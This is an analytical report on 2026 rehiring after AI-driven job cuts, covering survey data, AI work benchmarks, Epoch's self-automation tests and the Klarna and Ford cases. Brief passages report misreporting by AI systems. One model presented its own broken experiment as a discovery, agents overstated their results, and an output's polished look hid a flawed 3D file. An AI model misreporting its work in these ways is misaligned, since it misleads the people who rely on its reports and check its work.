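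Two of the reasons, incomplete adoption and rising demand, are not about what AI can do. If teams never fully adopted the tools, management failed by laying people off and then not putting the software to use. Rising demand can bring jobs back without any failure. Suppose the enquiry desk had cut correctly, from 20 people to 11, and the company then grew until 1,400 enquiries arrived each day. If the system still closed 80% of them, as it did on the day of the layoffs, the work left for staff would rise from 3,120 minutes to 4,368, and the desk would need 15 people. It would hire four, and a manager answering Robert Half's survey could truthfully say that the company had reinstated roles it cut because of AI.

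Demand was one of the top reasons in both countries, but public accounts of Robert Half's findings tend to omit it. The August press release lists the "top factors" as oversight, relationship management, institutional knowledge, and risk or compliance. It leaves out demand, which tied for first in Canada, but includes risk, which came three points lower there. Information Age's account and the AP story also leave out demand. A reader of any of the three would conclude that employers reinstated these roles only because AI fell short.

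Hiring was picking up generally. In the April survey, 66% of managers planned to increase permanent hiring in the second half of 2026, compared with 57% a year earlier. Some of them would have refilled old posts in that market even if their software had worked well. But managers who regret a layoff may credit growing sales rather than admit they misjudged the technology, so the 39% could also be too high. The published figures don't show how many managers cited only demand.

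Differences between fields weakly suggest that demand is not the whole explanation. TechSpot reports that 44% of employers in finance rehired, compared with 35% in human resources and 32% in technology. But 78% of technology managers expected to add permanent staff, compared with 74% in finance and 56% in human resources. If demand were driving most of the rehiring, technology should have the highest rehiring rate. Finance work involves more compliance checks and poorly documented bookkeeping, which would bring people back for other reasons, though three fields are too few to be sure.

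### The job that comes back

Dawn Fay, Robert Half's operational president, told WPXI that companies are "actually bringing employees back into the organization". The survey does not show that, because it counts reinstated roles, not former employees who were rehired.

The role may also have changed. Deborah Bottineau, a managing director at Robert Half in Canada, told HRD that employers should "rethink the role, not just repost it", and that many of these positions return with more emphasis on working with AI. So some of the Canadian 34% are probably new jobs built around the software, and those are weaker evidence that the original cut was a mistake.

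A rehired worker at the enquiry desk can have the same title as before but a very different job. Before the AI system, each of the 20 workers handled about 50 enquiries a day, 10 of them hard. Someone rehired to take escalated cases would handle 25, all of them hard. The software now handles the easy enquiries that used to give workers a rest between angry customers. This may be one reason why a third of the Canadian managers who reinstated roles mentioned burnout or strain among the staff who had stayed.

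## How well AI now does whole jobs

The AI that disappointed these employers is already out of date. The managers who reported reinstated roles in Robert Half's April survey had already installed the software, cut the jobs and filled them again, and Klarna and Ford had both begun adding people by June. The models behind the software aren't named in these accounts, but they can't have been released since the summer.

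The dates matter because AI has improved quickly since then. In October 2025, the best AI agent (a program that carries out a many-step task on its own) completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a client's standard. In November 2026, the best agent completed 41.3%. Many of the refilled jobs may not last if employers rehired because the software was weak, but better models will help employers less if they rehired because of how the jobs work.

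### Freelance projects

Both figures come from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers sold on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

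| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Jones (2025) wrote in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the first results suggested AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried", which was a fair reading at the time. The latest score, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is more than 16 times as high, although the agent still fails on most of the projects.

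More time and better tools explain some of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. But the testers had already extended the time limit and added software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, so much of the later improvement must come from the models. An employer that buys a good model but gives it poor tools may still get results close to the older ones.

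The attempts can also be expensive. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's price, and it failed five times out of six.

The index is a poor guide to customer service, where many of the disputed cuts took place, because it excludes any project that requires dealing directly with clients. It also excludes physical work and work whose results take months to judge.

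### Office work and customer service

AI does better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quotation. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. According to Brand and Burnham, the best-scoring AI in February 2026 matched or beat the professional 74% of the time.

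By September, five leading models had scored between 79% and 86% on the public tasks, but only 58% to 65% on an extended set from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to build such tests. Claude Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first on the extended set. Harder questions alone probably don't explain that change, so some developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks. An employer who chooses software by its published score could easily pick the wrong product.

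Even the lower scores seem high given the modest number of jobs that AI has replaced. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* noted early in 2026 that models had matched the experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. One reason for this gap is that GDPval supplies exactly the information each task needs. A real account manager may first have to find out which of three price lists is current.

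However, AI is getting better at finding what it needs in a messy set of files. APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, mixes the relevant documents with material from unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a best score of 75.5%, though on a revised version of the test that may not be exactly comparable.

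Scores are lower when an agent has to operate a company's systems, as customer service workers do. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, published results for multi-step tasks in eight areas of business, including customer service. The top scorer, Fable 5, succeeded on 51% of the tasks. The graders checked only the final state of the company's databases.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* uses a similar method, testing agents in simulated companies with their own inboxes, spreadsheets and support cases. The graders ignore the agent's reply, so an agent that tells a customer her refund is on its way gets no credit unless it has issued the refund. On personnel tasks, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the highest score, 43%. Zapier sells automation software, so it has no obvious reason to make automation look hard.

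ORGWorld is the closest thing to a test of a whole job. It puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the organisation's rules still apply. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Two employers who tried AI in the same month could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it because they used different models.

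Software that finishes a day's work seven times in ten could still allow a team to shrink, even though a worker with that record would soon lose her job, provided someone notices the failures in time.

### What Epoch found when it tested its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the work of its own staff. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch listed what it expects from an employee's work and scored each model by the share of the list it satisfied. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

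A score of 65% does not mean that an employer could do without 65% of the staff. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have satisfied the easier items on the list. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was studying.

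Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports the results. Graders again marked the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task.

Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard Epoch expects of a contractor. This is a lower standard, but it is the relevant one for employers that already contract out such work.

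The typical failures in the research tasks were errors of judgement. Models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready.

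Epoch's work is also unusual. Few of the people laid off for AI were designing experiments, and a claims department might accept dull but correct writing that a research group would reject. But Epoch's staff know far more about AI than most employers do, and they still couldn't hand most of their work over to it.

### Whether the rehiring is temporary

Some researchers expect AI to change most office jobs more than it eliminates them. Brand and Burnham argued in February that even very high scores on tests like these would not mean that AI had automated whole professions. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking it.

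How much work this leaves for people depends on how often the software succeeds. Suppose an agency has 100 projects that would each take a person ten hours, or 1,000 hours in all. Software attempts all of them, and 41 are good enough. Someone has to spend an hour checking each project and then redo the other 59 from scratch. That takes 690 hours, 31% less than without the software. If 90 projects were good enough, the agency would need only 200 hours, half of them for checking. Better software would leave far fewer people employed, and they would spend a much larger share of their time checking.

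The agency could save most of the checking time if the software reliably identified the projects it had got wrong, but so far it often doesn't. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

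More recent models have similar trouble. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Accountability is a weaker reason to expect people to keep these jobs. If an insurer's software wrongly refuses a death claim, the claimant's lawyer will write to the insurer, however good the model is, so the insurer needs someone who can take responsibility for its decisions. But one manager can take responsibility for thousands of decisions, so accountability alone protects few jobs.

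Knowledge gained on the job could protect more workers from being replaced. A bookkeeper who is surprised by a supplier's December invoice one year remembers it the next. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played the same complex board game repeatedly. An employer can get around this by writing down what the bookkeeper knows for the software while she still works there.

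People who think the rehiring is temporary point to how fast AI is improving. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about every three months since October 2025. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) argues that AI's ability to do office work may grow much faster than the economy can create new work and train people for it. He also cautions against projecting the doubling forward, since no score can exceed 100%. One more doubling would take the best score to about 83%, and after that its growth would have to slow.

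Software development is the best example of what is expected in other fields. AI already finishes programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. In a test that Epoch launched in June, models worked alone for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%.

Programming may be a misleading guide to other jobs, though, because a developer can often run a program and see at once whether it works. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on freelance projects that had taken people longer. The agents finished some of the long projects in minutes and failed at some of the quick ones, such as transcribing music. So an agent that can do a week's worth of programming may still be unable to handle a complaint that would take a person ten minutes.

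Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest models almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He says their remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors. But he adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

Some early evidence comes from Upwork, the market that supplied the freelance projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients are evidently still paying people to work with AI. But the total number of projects could have fallen even if AI-related ones are larger, and OpenAI benefits if people believe its products create work.

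The two views lead to different predictions about the jobs that employers refilled in 2026. If employers still need people for checking and context, most of these jobs should still exist in 2028, but with more review and more difficult cases. Employers that cut them again would have to rehire again. If the older software was the main problem, employers will cut many of the same jobs again in 2027 or 2028 without needing to refill them.

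The second cut seems more likely in routine work where mistakes show up quickly, such as simple refunds. Employers will probably hand such tasks to a model once it does them reliably, as Epoch did with its basic charts. Jobs that consist mostly of disputed claims or undocumented accounts should last longer. Even there, an employer may need fewer people than it has just rehired, because software will settle more of the moderately difficult cases.

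## Klarna's return to human customer service staff

Klarna, the first company the AP story names as rehiring, never stopped using human customer service agents. Its AI assistant took over most customer service chats in early 2024 and has taken over more since. In 2025 the company began looking for a different kind of human agent to handle some of the remaining chats. Accounts of the case often confuse Klarna's own employees, whose number has halved since 2022, with its customer service agents, most of whom work for outside contractors and don't appear in its headcount.

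### The assistant and the 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna announced that the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries dropped by 25%, and satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected a $40 million gain.

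The figure of 700 converts chats into working time and is not a count of people who lost their jobs. If 700 people shared 2.3 million conversations a month, each would handle about 3,300, or one every three minutes in a 160-hour month. Yet customers had been taking 11 minutes per chat with human agents. Those agents may have handled several chats at once, part of the 11 minutes was presumably waiting, and Klarna may have excluded chats that the assistant escalated.

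Klarna's AI assistant seems to have commonly passed customers to human staff. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the help documents accurately and soon passed Orosz to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes Orosz describing the assistant as "a filter to get to customer support".

The equal satisfaction scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. A customer asking whether a payment has gone through is much easier to please than one disputing the bill for a parcel that never came. If the assistant handles the first kind of chat and people handle the second, equal average scores may well mean that the assistant is doing worse than a person would have done with the same easy chats.

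Klarna also had many easy chats to automate. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, its co-founder and chief executive, later admitted that the company had not been the best at automated phone menus and lists of frequently asked questions, according to March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. A company with a good help page would have had fewer easy chats, and so less to gain from a chatbot.

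Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell in 2024, the year the assistant launched, at about the same rate as the year before. They fell 16%, from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, and then 15%, to $203 million in 2024. The newsletter Fintech Takes took these figures from the filing Klarna made before listing its shares in New York. The value of purchases made through Klarna grew by a little over 10% in both years, so faster growth in 2024 doesn't explain why costs didn't fall faster. The assistant may still have kept costs falling after the easier savings had run out.

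### How the workforce halved

The same filing, as reported by Banking Dive, gives the number of Klarna's full-time employees at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The September 2025 figure below comes from Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)*. The last figure is calculated from the February 2026 results, in which Klarna (2026) reported a 49% decline in headcount since the end of 2022.

| Date | Klarna employees | Change since the row above |
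|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | – |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 | −21% |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 | −21% |
| September 2025 | 2,907 | −15% |
| End of 2025 | about 2,820 | −3% |

Few of the 700 agents' jobs can be in this table, because Klarna outsources its customer service work, as Fortune (2024) noted in August. Investors immediately saw the risk to outsourced workers, and shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance plunged when Klarna announced the figure of 700.

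It is unclear how many customer service agents at Klarna's contractors lost work. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*, a machine-written summary, says Klarna expected its customer service staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300. The 2,300 figure may simply be 3,000 minus the 700 in the title.

Most of the decline in Klarna's own workforce seems to have come from not replacing employees who left. In December 2024, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had stopped hiring a year earlier and that headcount had fallen mostly through attrition (Fortune, 2024). To win employees over, he promised them a share of any productivity gains in their pay. In February 2026, he put attrition at about 20% a year (Fortune, 2026). The workforce shrank at almost exactly that rate in 2024, so the hiring freeze could account for that year's decline without any layoffs.

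The decline in 2023 is harder to explain this way. Headcount fell just as fast that year, although the freeze began only near the end. Either Klarna was already hiring very few people or some of the departures were not voluntary.

Klarna stopped hiring shortly before it had a month of results from the assistant, so the freeze resembles an anticipatory cut, except that Klarna left posts empty instead of laying people off. In its filing, the company attributed its smaller workforce to a strategic decision to reduce headcount and to its use of AI, but did not say how much each contributed.

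Some accounts overstate the decline or its connection to AI. Accounts that start from a workforce of more than 7,000 in 2022 include people who left before Klarna had worked with OpenAI. The company laid off about 700 employees that year, as the boom in financial technology ended. Stock Analysis lists 5,545 employees at the end of 2023, nearly 1,200 more than the filing does. By its figures, headcount fell 38% in 2024, the assistant's first year, but the actual decline was 21%.

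### What Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg

The change became public on 8 May 2025 in a Bloomberg interview with Siemiatkowski. He said that cost seemed to have been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person, and said that Klarna would invest in the quality of its human support. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the article as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

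Later reports put more of the blame on AI than he did in his quoted remarks. Bloomberg's own summary was that his cost-cutting, fuelled by advances in AI, had gone too far, but none of the remarks it quoted include the words "too far". Bussewitz wrote that the company's reliance on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far, and Joshua Hong wrote the same of its "reliance on automation".

Siemiatkowski was also unhappy with the human agents Klarna already had. In a podcast interview that March reported later in May, he said customer service had historically depended on outsourced agents who had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates". He wanted skilled agents who understood and loved the product. Some of the low quality he complained about therefore seems to have come from cheap human service, which Klarna was already buying before it had a chatbot.

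The recruitment drive was tiny, with two of the new agents working at the time of the interview. They were freelancers who chose their own hours and could work from anywhere in Sweden, an arrangement Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". Ivanova gives their starting pay as 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. Siemiatkowski hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers.

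At 400 kronor an hour, one of these agents would earn about $74,000 for working 1,800 hours a year. Klarna expected to gain $40 million from having AI do the work of 700 agents, which is about $57,000 per agent if the gain was for a full year. The comparison is rough, since the $40 million may be what remained after Klarna had paid for the AI, but it is consistent with a plan to pay more for better service.

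Bloomberg reported that Klarna hoped the new agents would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" who worked for its contractors. Siemiatkowski did not propose giving the new agents any of the chats that the AI assistant was already handling.

A Klarna spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelancers, and was "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to fall from about 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. He thought better technology would very likely speed up the decline within 12 months.

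### Where Klarna stood in late 2026

The assistant's share of the work has grown since that interview. WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* puts it at 80% of all customer service chats, up from two-thirds at launch, and says customer satisfaction has not fallen. The consultancy's paper, published in May 2026, draws on Klarna's annual report and press releases.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 800 agents. By November he had raised this to 853 and put the savings at about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). The rise from 700 to 853 is 22%. Klarna's active customers increased by 28% in 2025 alone, so much of the assistant's extra work may have come from serving more customers.

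Much of the $60 million that Klarna claims to have saved must be money it believes it would have spent on more agents as it grew, unless the figure covers more than one year. Klarna spent $37 million less on customer service and operations in 2024 than in 2023. In the second quarter of 2025 it spent $51 million, about the same rate as in 2024.

Klarna's spending on customer service has since begun to rise. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $58 million on customer service and operations, 14% more than a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Revenue grew by 27% and active customers by 8%, so this spending rose by about 5% per customer but fell as a share of revenue. Some of the increase may have paid for better human agents, but it may also have paid for software or reflect exchange rates, since Klarna reports in dollars and has most of its staff in Europe.

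The decline in headcount seems to have slowed. Google listed Klarna as having 2,830 employees at the end of August 2026, but this is so close to the figure for the end of 2025 that it may be out of date. Klarna's third-quarter results, published on 17 November, show 122 million active customers and revenue up 12% to just over $1 billion (Klarna, 2026).

Siemiatkowski still expects Klarna to shrink to fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. If 20% of the staff left each year and Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 during 2027. So unless departures slow a lot, or he is being very cautious, his forecast leaves room for Klarna to replace more than half of the people who leave.

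In November 2026 a Klarna spokesperson told Hong that the company needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases". It had begun hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people directly into customer service to learn where customers most valued a human touch. Unlike the freelancers of 2025, they seem to be Klarna's own employees. They apparently help decide which work humans should do, so Klarna had not settled this two and a half years after launching the assistant.

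Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), also published on 17 November, announced a "Klarna AI-assistant" that shops for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage. It is separate from the customer service assistant. Its usage figures could be mistaken for newer figures on that assistant, but they will not show how many customer service chats still reach a person.

### Whether it was a retreat

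Critics have described Klarna's changes in 2025 as a retreat from a mistake. The customer service trade publication CX Dive quoted an analyst who said customers had increasingly complained about impersonal exchanges and limited access to human help. The analyst Kate Leggett said Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

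Shortly before Klarna listed its shares in September 2025, three employees said anonymously that the company was telling staff their roles were no longer needed and moving them into customer support, according to Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*. This suggests that Klarna did not have enough good agents, since a company that did would be unlikely to ask engineers to answer customers.

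Klarna may also have moved engineers and marketers to customer support because it no longer needed them in their previous roles and its chief executive preferred attrition to layoffs. The move kept them employed, and anyone who disliked the new job could resign. Such a resignation would count as natural attrition, even though the employee might have felt pushed out.

Siemiatkowski presents the human agents as an addition to the AI assistant. At a London conference in June 2025, he compared human service to VIP treatment and said that "two things can be true at the same time", as Davis (2025) reports in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*. He told the podcast that AI often handled basic tasks more efficiently, but that customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled agent.

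The figures fit his account better. If the assistant's share of chats rose from two-thirds to 80%, the human share fell from a third to a fifth. People would then be handling more chats than at launch only if the total had grown by more than two-thirds. Klarna's active customers increased by 31%, from 93 million to 122 million, between the end of 2024 and late 2026. Growth during 2024 would add to that, but probably not enough to reach two-thirds. Human agents are therefore probably handling fewer chats than in early 2024, although the remaining ones may take longer, as in the hypothetical enquiry desk example.

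His admission about quality is still credible because it was awkward for him. Klarna had postponed its share listing only a month before the interview, and he had spent two years telling investors how much AI was saving. Klarna seems to have given up on running customer service as cheaply as possible while continuing to automate it.

That makes Klarna a poor fit for the four kinds of reversal:

- Klarna is not known to have recalled anyone. The agents whose work the assistant took over mostly worked for contractors, so Klarna could not have given them back jobs it had never employed them in.
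- Reinstated roles are also hard to find. The freelance posts were new, and Klarna meant them to replace outsourced agents who were still working.
- The closest match is similar work under different terms. Freelancers in Sweden, and later a few direct employees, took on customer service of the kind that contractors' agents had done, with more skill expected of them.
- Klarna did not drop its plan to shrink. It kept letting its workforce decline after the interview and still expected further falls in 2026.

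Klarna therefore counts as an AI boomerang only in the loosest sense. It has disclosed two new agents, plus an unspecified "small number". Total human staffing in customer service may have risen or fallen, depending on the number of contractors, but Klarna's own headcount fell and its use of AI rose.

### How a 2025 decision became 2026 news

Bussewitz correctly dated the recruitment to "last year", but other coverage in 2026 made it sound recent. In March 2026, when the pilot was ten months old, *Klarnas, Pivot*, an Ad Hoc News article for investors, said that Klarna "is piloting" a model that combines technology more closely with human employees, and called this a near-term correction.

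Value the Markets' *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* appeared that June. It mentions May 2025, but its headline presents the challenges as current. It says customers had objected to "relying solely on an AI system", though Klarna never relied only on AI. It also describes the headcount of about 3,400 at the end of 2024 as a target, but that was the actual figure.

*Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026), published on a Polish telecommunications site in August, states in its headline that Klarna laid off 700 workers and learned an unexpected lesson about AI. The lesson was that difficult cases need experts. The claim about layoffs is wrong, because the figure of 700 refers to the number of agents whose work the assistant was said to do. The mistake is easy to make because Klarna did lay off about 700 people in 2022, for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

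Even an article that defended Klarna repeated part of this story. March wrote in 2025 that the company had "let go of" 40% of its staff because of its investments in AI, although Siemiatkowski had attributed most of the decline to people leaving voluntarily. A reader who combines these accounts will think Klarna dismissed hundreds of its own agents, failed with a chatbot and rehired the agents in 2026. Hong's article in November didn't date the original recruitment either, and it cited Klarna alongside Ford's hiring in June as an example of companies discovering the limits of AI. Anyone who counts both as cases from 2026 will overestimate how quickly such reversals are spreading.

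## What Ford, Amazon, Alphabet and other employers did

In June 2026, Ford executives said that the company had relied too heavily on automated quality tools and too little on its most experienced engineers, and that it had added about 350 veteran engineers over three years. Several news outlets reported that Ford had rehired engineers it had replaced with software, but Ford is not on record as having laid off any engineer because of AI. The case is good evidence that AI can disappoint an employer that sets it up without enough expert help, but it offers little evidence that employers are reversing layoffs attributed to AI.

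### What Ford's quality tools did

Ford used AI both on the assembly line and in design. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an assembly-line system that uses off-the-shelf smartphones to check hose and electrical connections. If a connection looks wrong, the system alerts the operator, who can correct it before the component moves down the line. Ford told Rogelberg it had more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants and they performed millions of inspections. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, reports 900 AI-assisted cameras, which may be an older count.

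Ford has described the design tools only briefly. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters on 24 June that the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements" would be enough to produce a high-quality product. His remarks appear in SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, a repost of the Bloomberg report that most later coverage relied on.

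Design software and assembly-line cameras could both work as intended and still miss a fault. Suppose a truck's written requirements say that a coolant hose must withstand a certain heat and pressure. The software checks the hose against them and finds nothing wrong. An engineer who worked on an earlier model would notice that the hose runs too close to a bracket and will wear through after three winters, but nobody ever wrote that down. On the assembly line, a camera confirms that each hose is properly attached, so every truck passes and eventually leaks.

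Poon's explanation is consistent with this kind of failure. He said AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it", and that Ford had not paid enough attention to engineers who had been through many product cycles. Some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. CBT News reported that the systems were less reliable than expected, especially when Ford gave them incomplete or limited data.

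Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Neither executive gave an error rate. The cameras may have missed loose connections, raised too many false alarms, or worked well while the real faults lay in the designs.

### What the veteran engineers do

The engineers, known inside Ford as "gray beards", mostly do work that the cameras never did. They run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for ways a part could fail, before the design reaches a factory. A Ford representative called them "internal auditors". They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools.

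Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) gives an example of their work. While testing a new option for the Explorer SUV before its launch, a specialist named Samuel Matt and his team found that part of the manual tailgate closure didn't work. If the fault was in the design, a camera checking for correct assembly would have missed it.

Ford kept its cameras and added people at an earlier stage, where mistakes are cheaper to fix.

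Rosenholtz argues in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that Ford brought workers back temporarily "to train their own replacements". The suspicion is understandable, because Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, has said that AI will replace "literally half of all white-collar workers". But Ford has not described the jobs as temporary, and the weekly reviews will be useful for as long as the company designs new vehicles. Ford could still need fewer new hires later if the tools learn enough from these engineers.

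### Where the 350 came from

Accounts differ on where the engineers came from, partly because Ford has described them in more than one way. Bloomberg reported that Ford had hired 350 over three years, "many of them former employees" and others from suppliers, and Rogelberg mentions the same two groups. In a statement to the car site Motor1, which Rosenholtz added to his article on 2 July, Ford said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Carscoops says the engineers came from other carmakers, suppliers and within Ford.

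These descriptions can all be true. A former employee who returns after five years at a supplier could count as new talent, as someone from a supplier, or as a rehire. Ford has not said how many of the 350 were former employees, so "many" could mean 60 or 200. It also has not said how many were promotions. If 100 were, Ford hired about 250 people from outside, including any former employees.

Galhotra said "We brought back technical specialists", which sounds as if Ford rehired former workers. But Carscoops notes that technical specialists are not a new idea at Ford, so he may have meant that the company brought back the role rather than the people.

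The best-documented loss of expertise at Ford came before the current wave of AI, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Carscoops traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring under then-chief executive Jim Hackett, in which Ford cut 7,000 jobs. Ford said the cuts would flatten its management and make the company more agile and less bureaucratic. Even if all 350 specialists had lost their jobs in 2019, they would be only 5% of those cut, and some of the former employees probably retired or left for other firms.

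Ford's hiring also began in mid-2023, three years before the company announced it. Hong dates the hiring to June 2026, when Ford made the announcement. In 2023, Ford put its engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality teams under Galhotra. It also had serious problems with its redesigned Super Duty truck that year. Carscoops reports that Ford lost $1 billion as hundreds of defects forced it to slow production and hold finished trucks for manual inspection. The hiring looks like part of the response to those problems.

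AI could still have reduced the number of engineers at Ford if managers trusted the automated systems and saw no need to replace experienced people who retired. That would resemble Klarna's hiring freeze and fit Galhotra's remark about relying more and more on automation. But no Ford executive quoted in these accounts said the tools had led the company to employ fewer engineers.

### How Ford's hiring became a layoff story

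Within two weeks of Poon's remarks, some outlets had added layoffs to the story. In *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, published on a Detroit television station's website on 1 July, Ziegler (2026) wrote that Ford had hired a reported 300 engineers "after laying them off for AI". The technology site BGR published a similar account on 6 July, four days after Ford's statement about promotions and new talent appeared. In that article, *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, Bradley (2026) wrote that Ford had fired many engineers in favour of AI, made a worse product and rehired "those engineers".

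The word "rehire" probably caused much of the confusion. Readers who learn that a company rehired engineers because its AI fell short will naturally assume the engineers had left because of the AI. Bloomberg's report used "rehire" in its headline but mentioned no AI layoffs.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the Ford case as an AI incident in its public database of harm involving AI, under the title *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026). The entry draws on an Inc. article and a Business Insider article that names two of Ford's systems, AiTriz and MAIVs. Because it relies on these press reports, it is not independent evidence that AI caused any recall. Poon and Galhotra said the tools had not delivered the quality Ford wanted, which is a weaker claim than saying the tools caused particular defects.

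### What the engineers and the AI achieved

Ford's quality has improved by at least one respected measure. The research firm JD Power asks owners about problems in the first 90 days of ownership and ranks brands by problems per 100 vehicles. Ford ranked tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 and first in the results published on 25 June 2026. Only two luxury brands, Porsche and Genesis, did better.

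Farley told Bloomberg TV that warranty and recall costs were coming down and that the improvements were worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" to Ford. He did not say how much of the saving came from the specialists.

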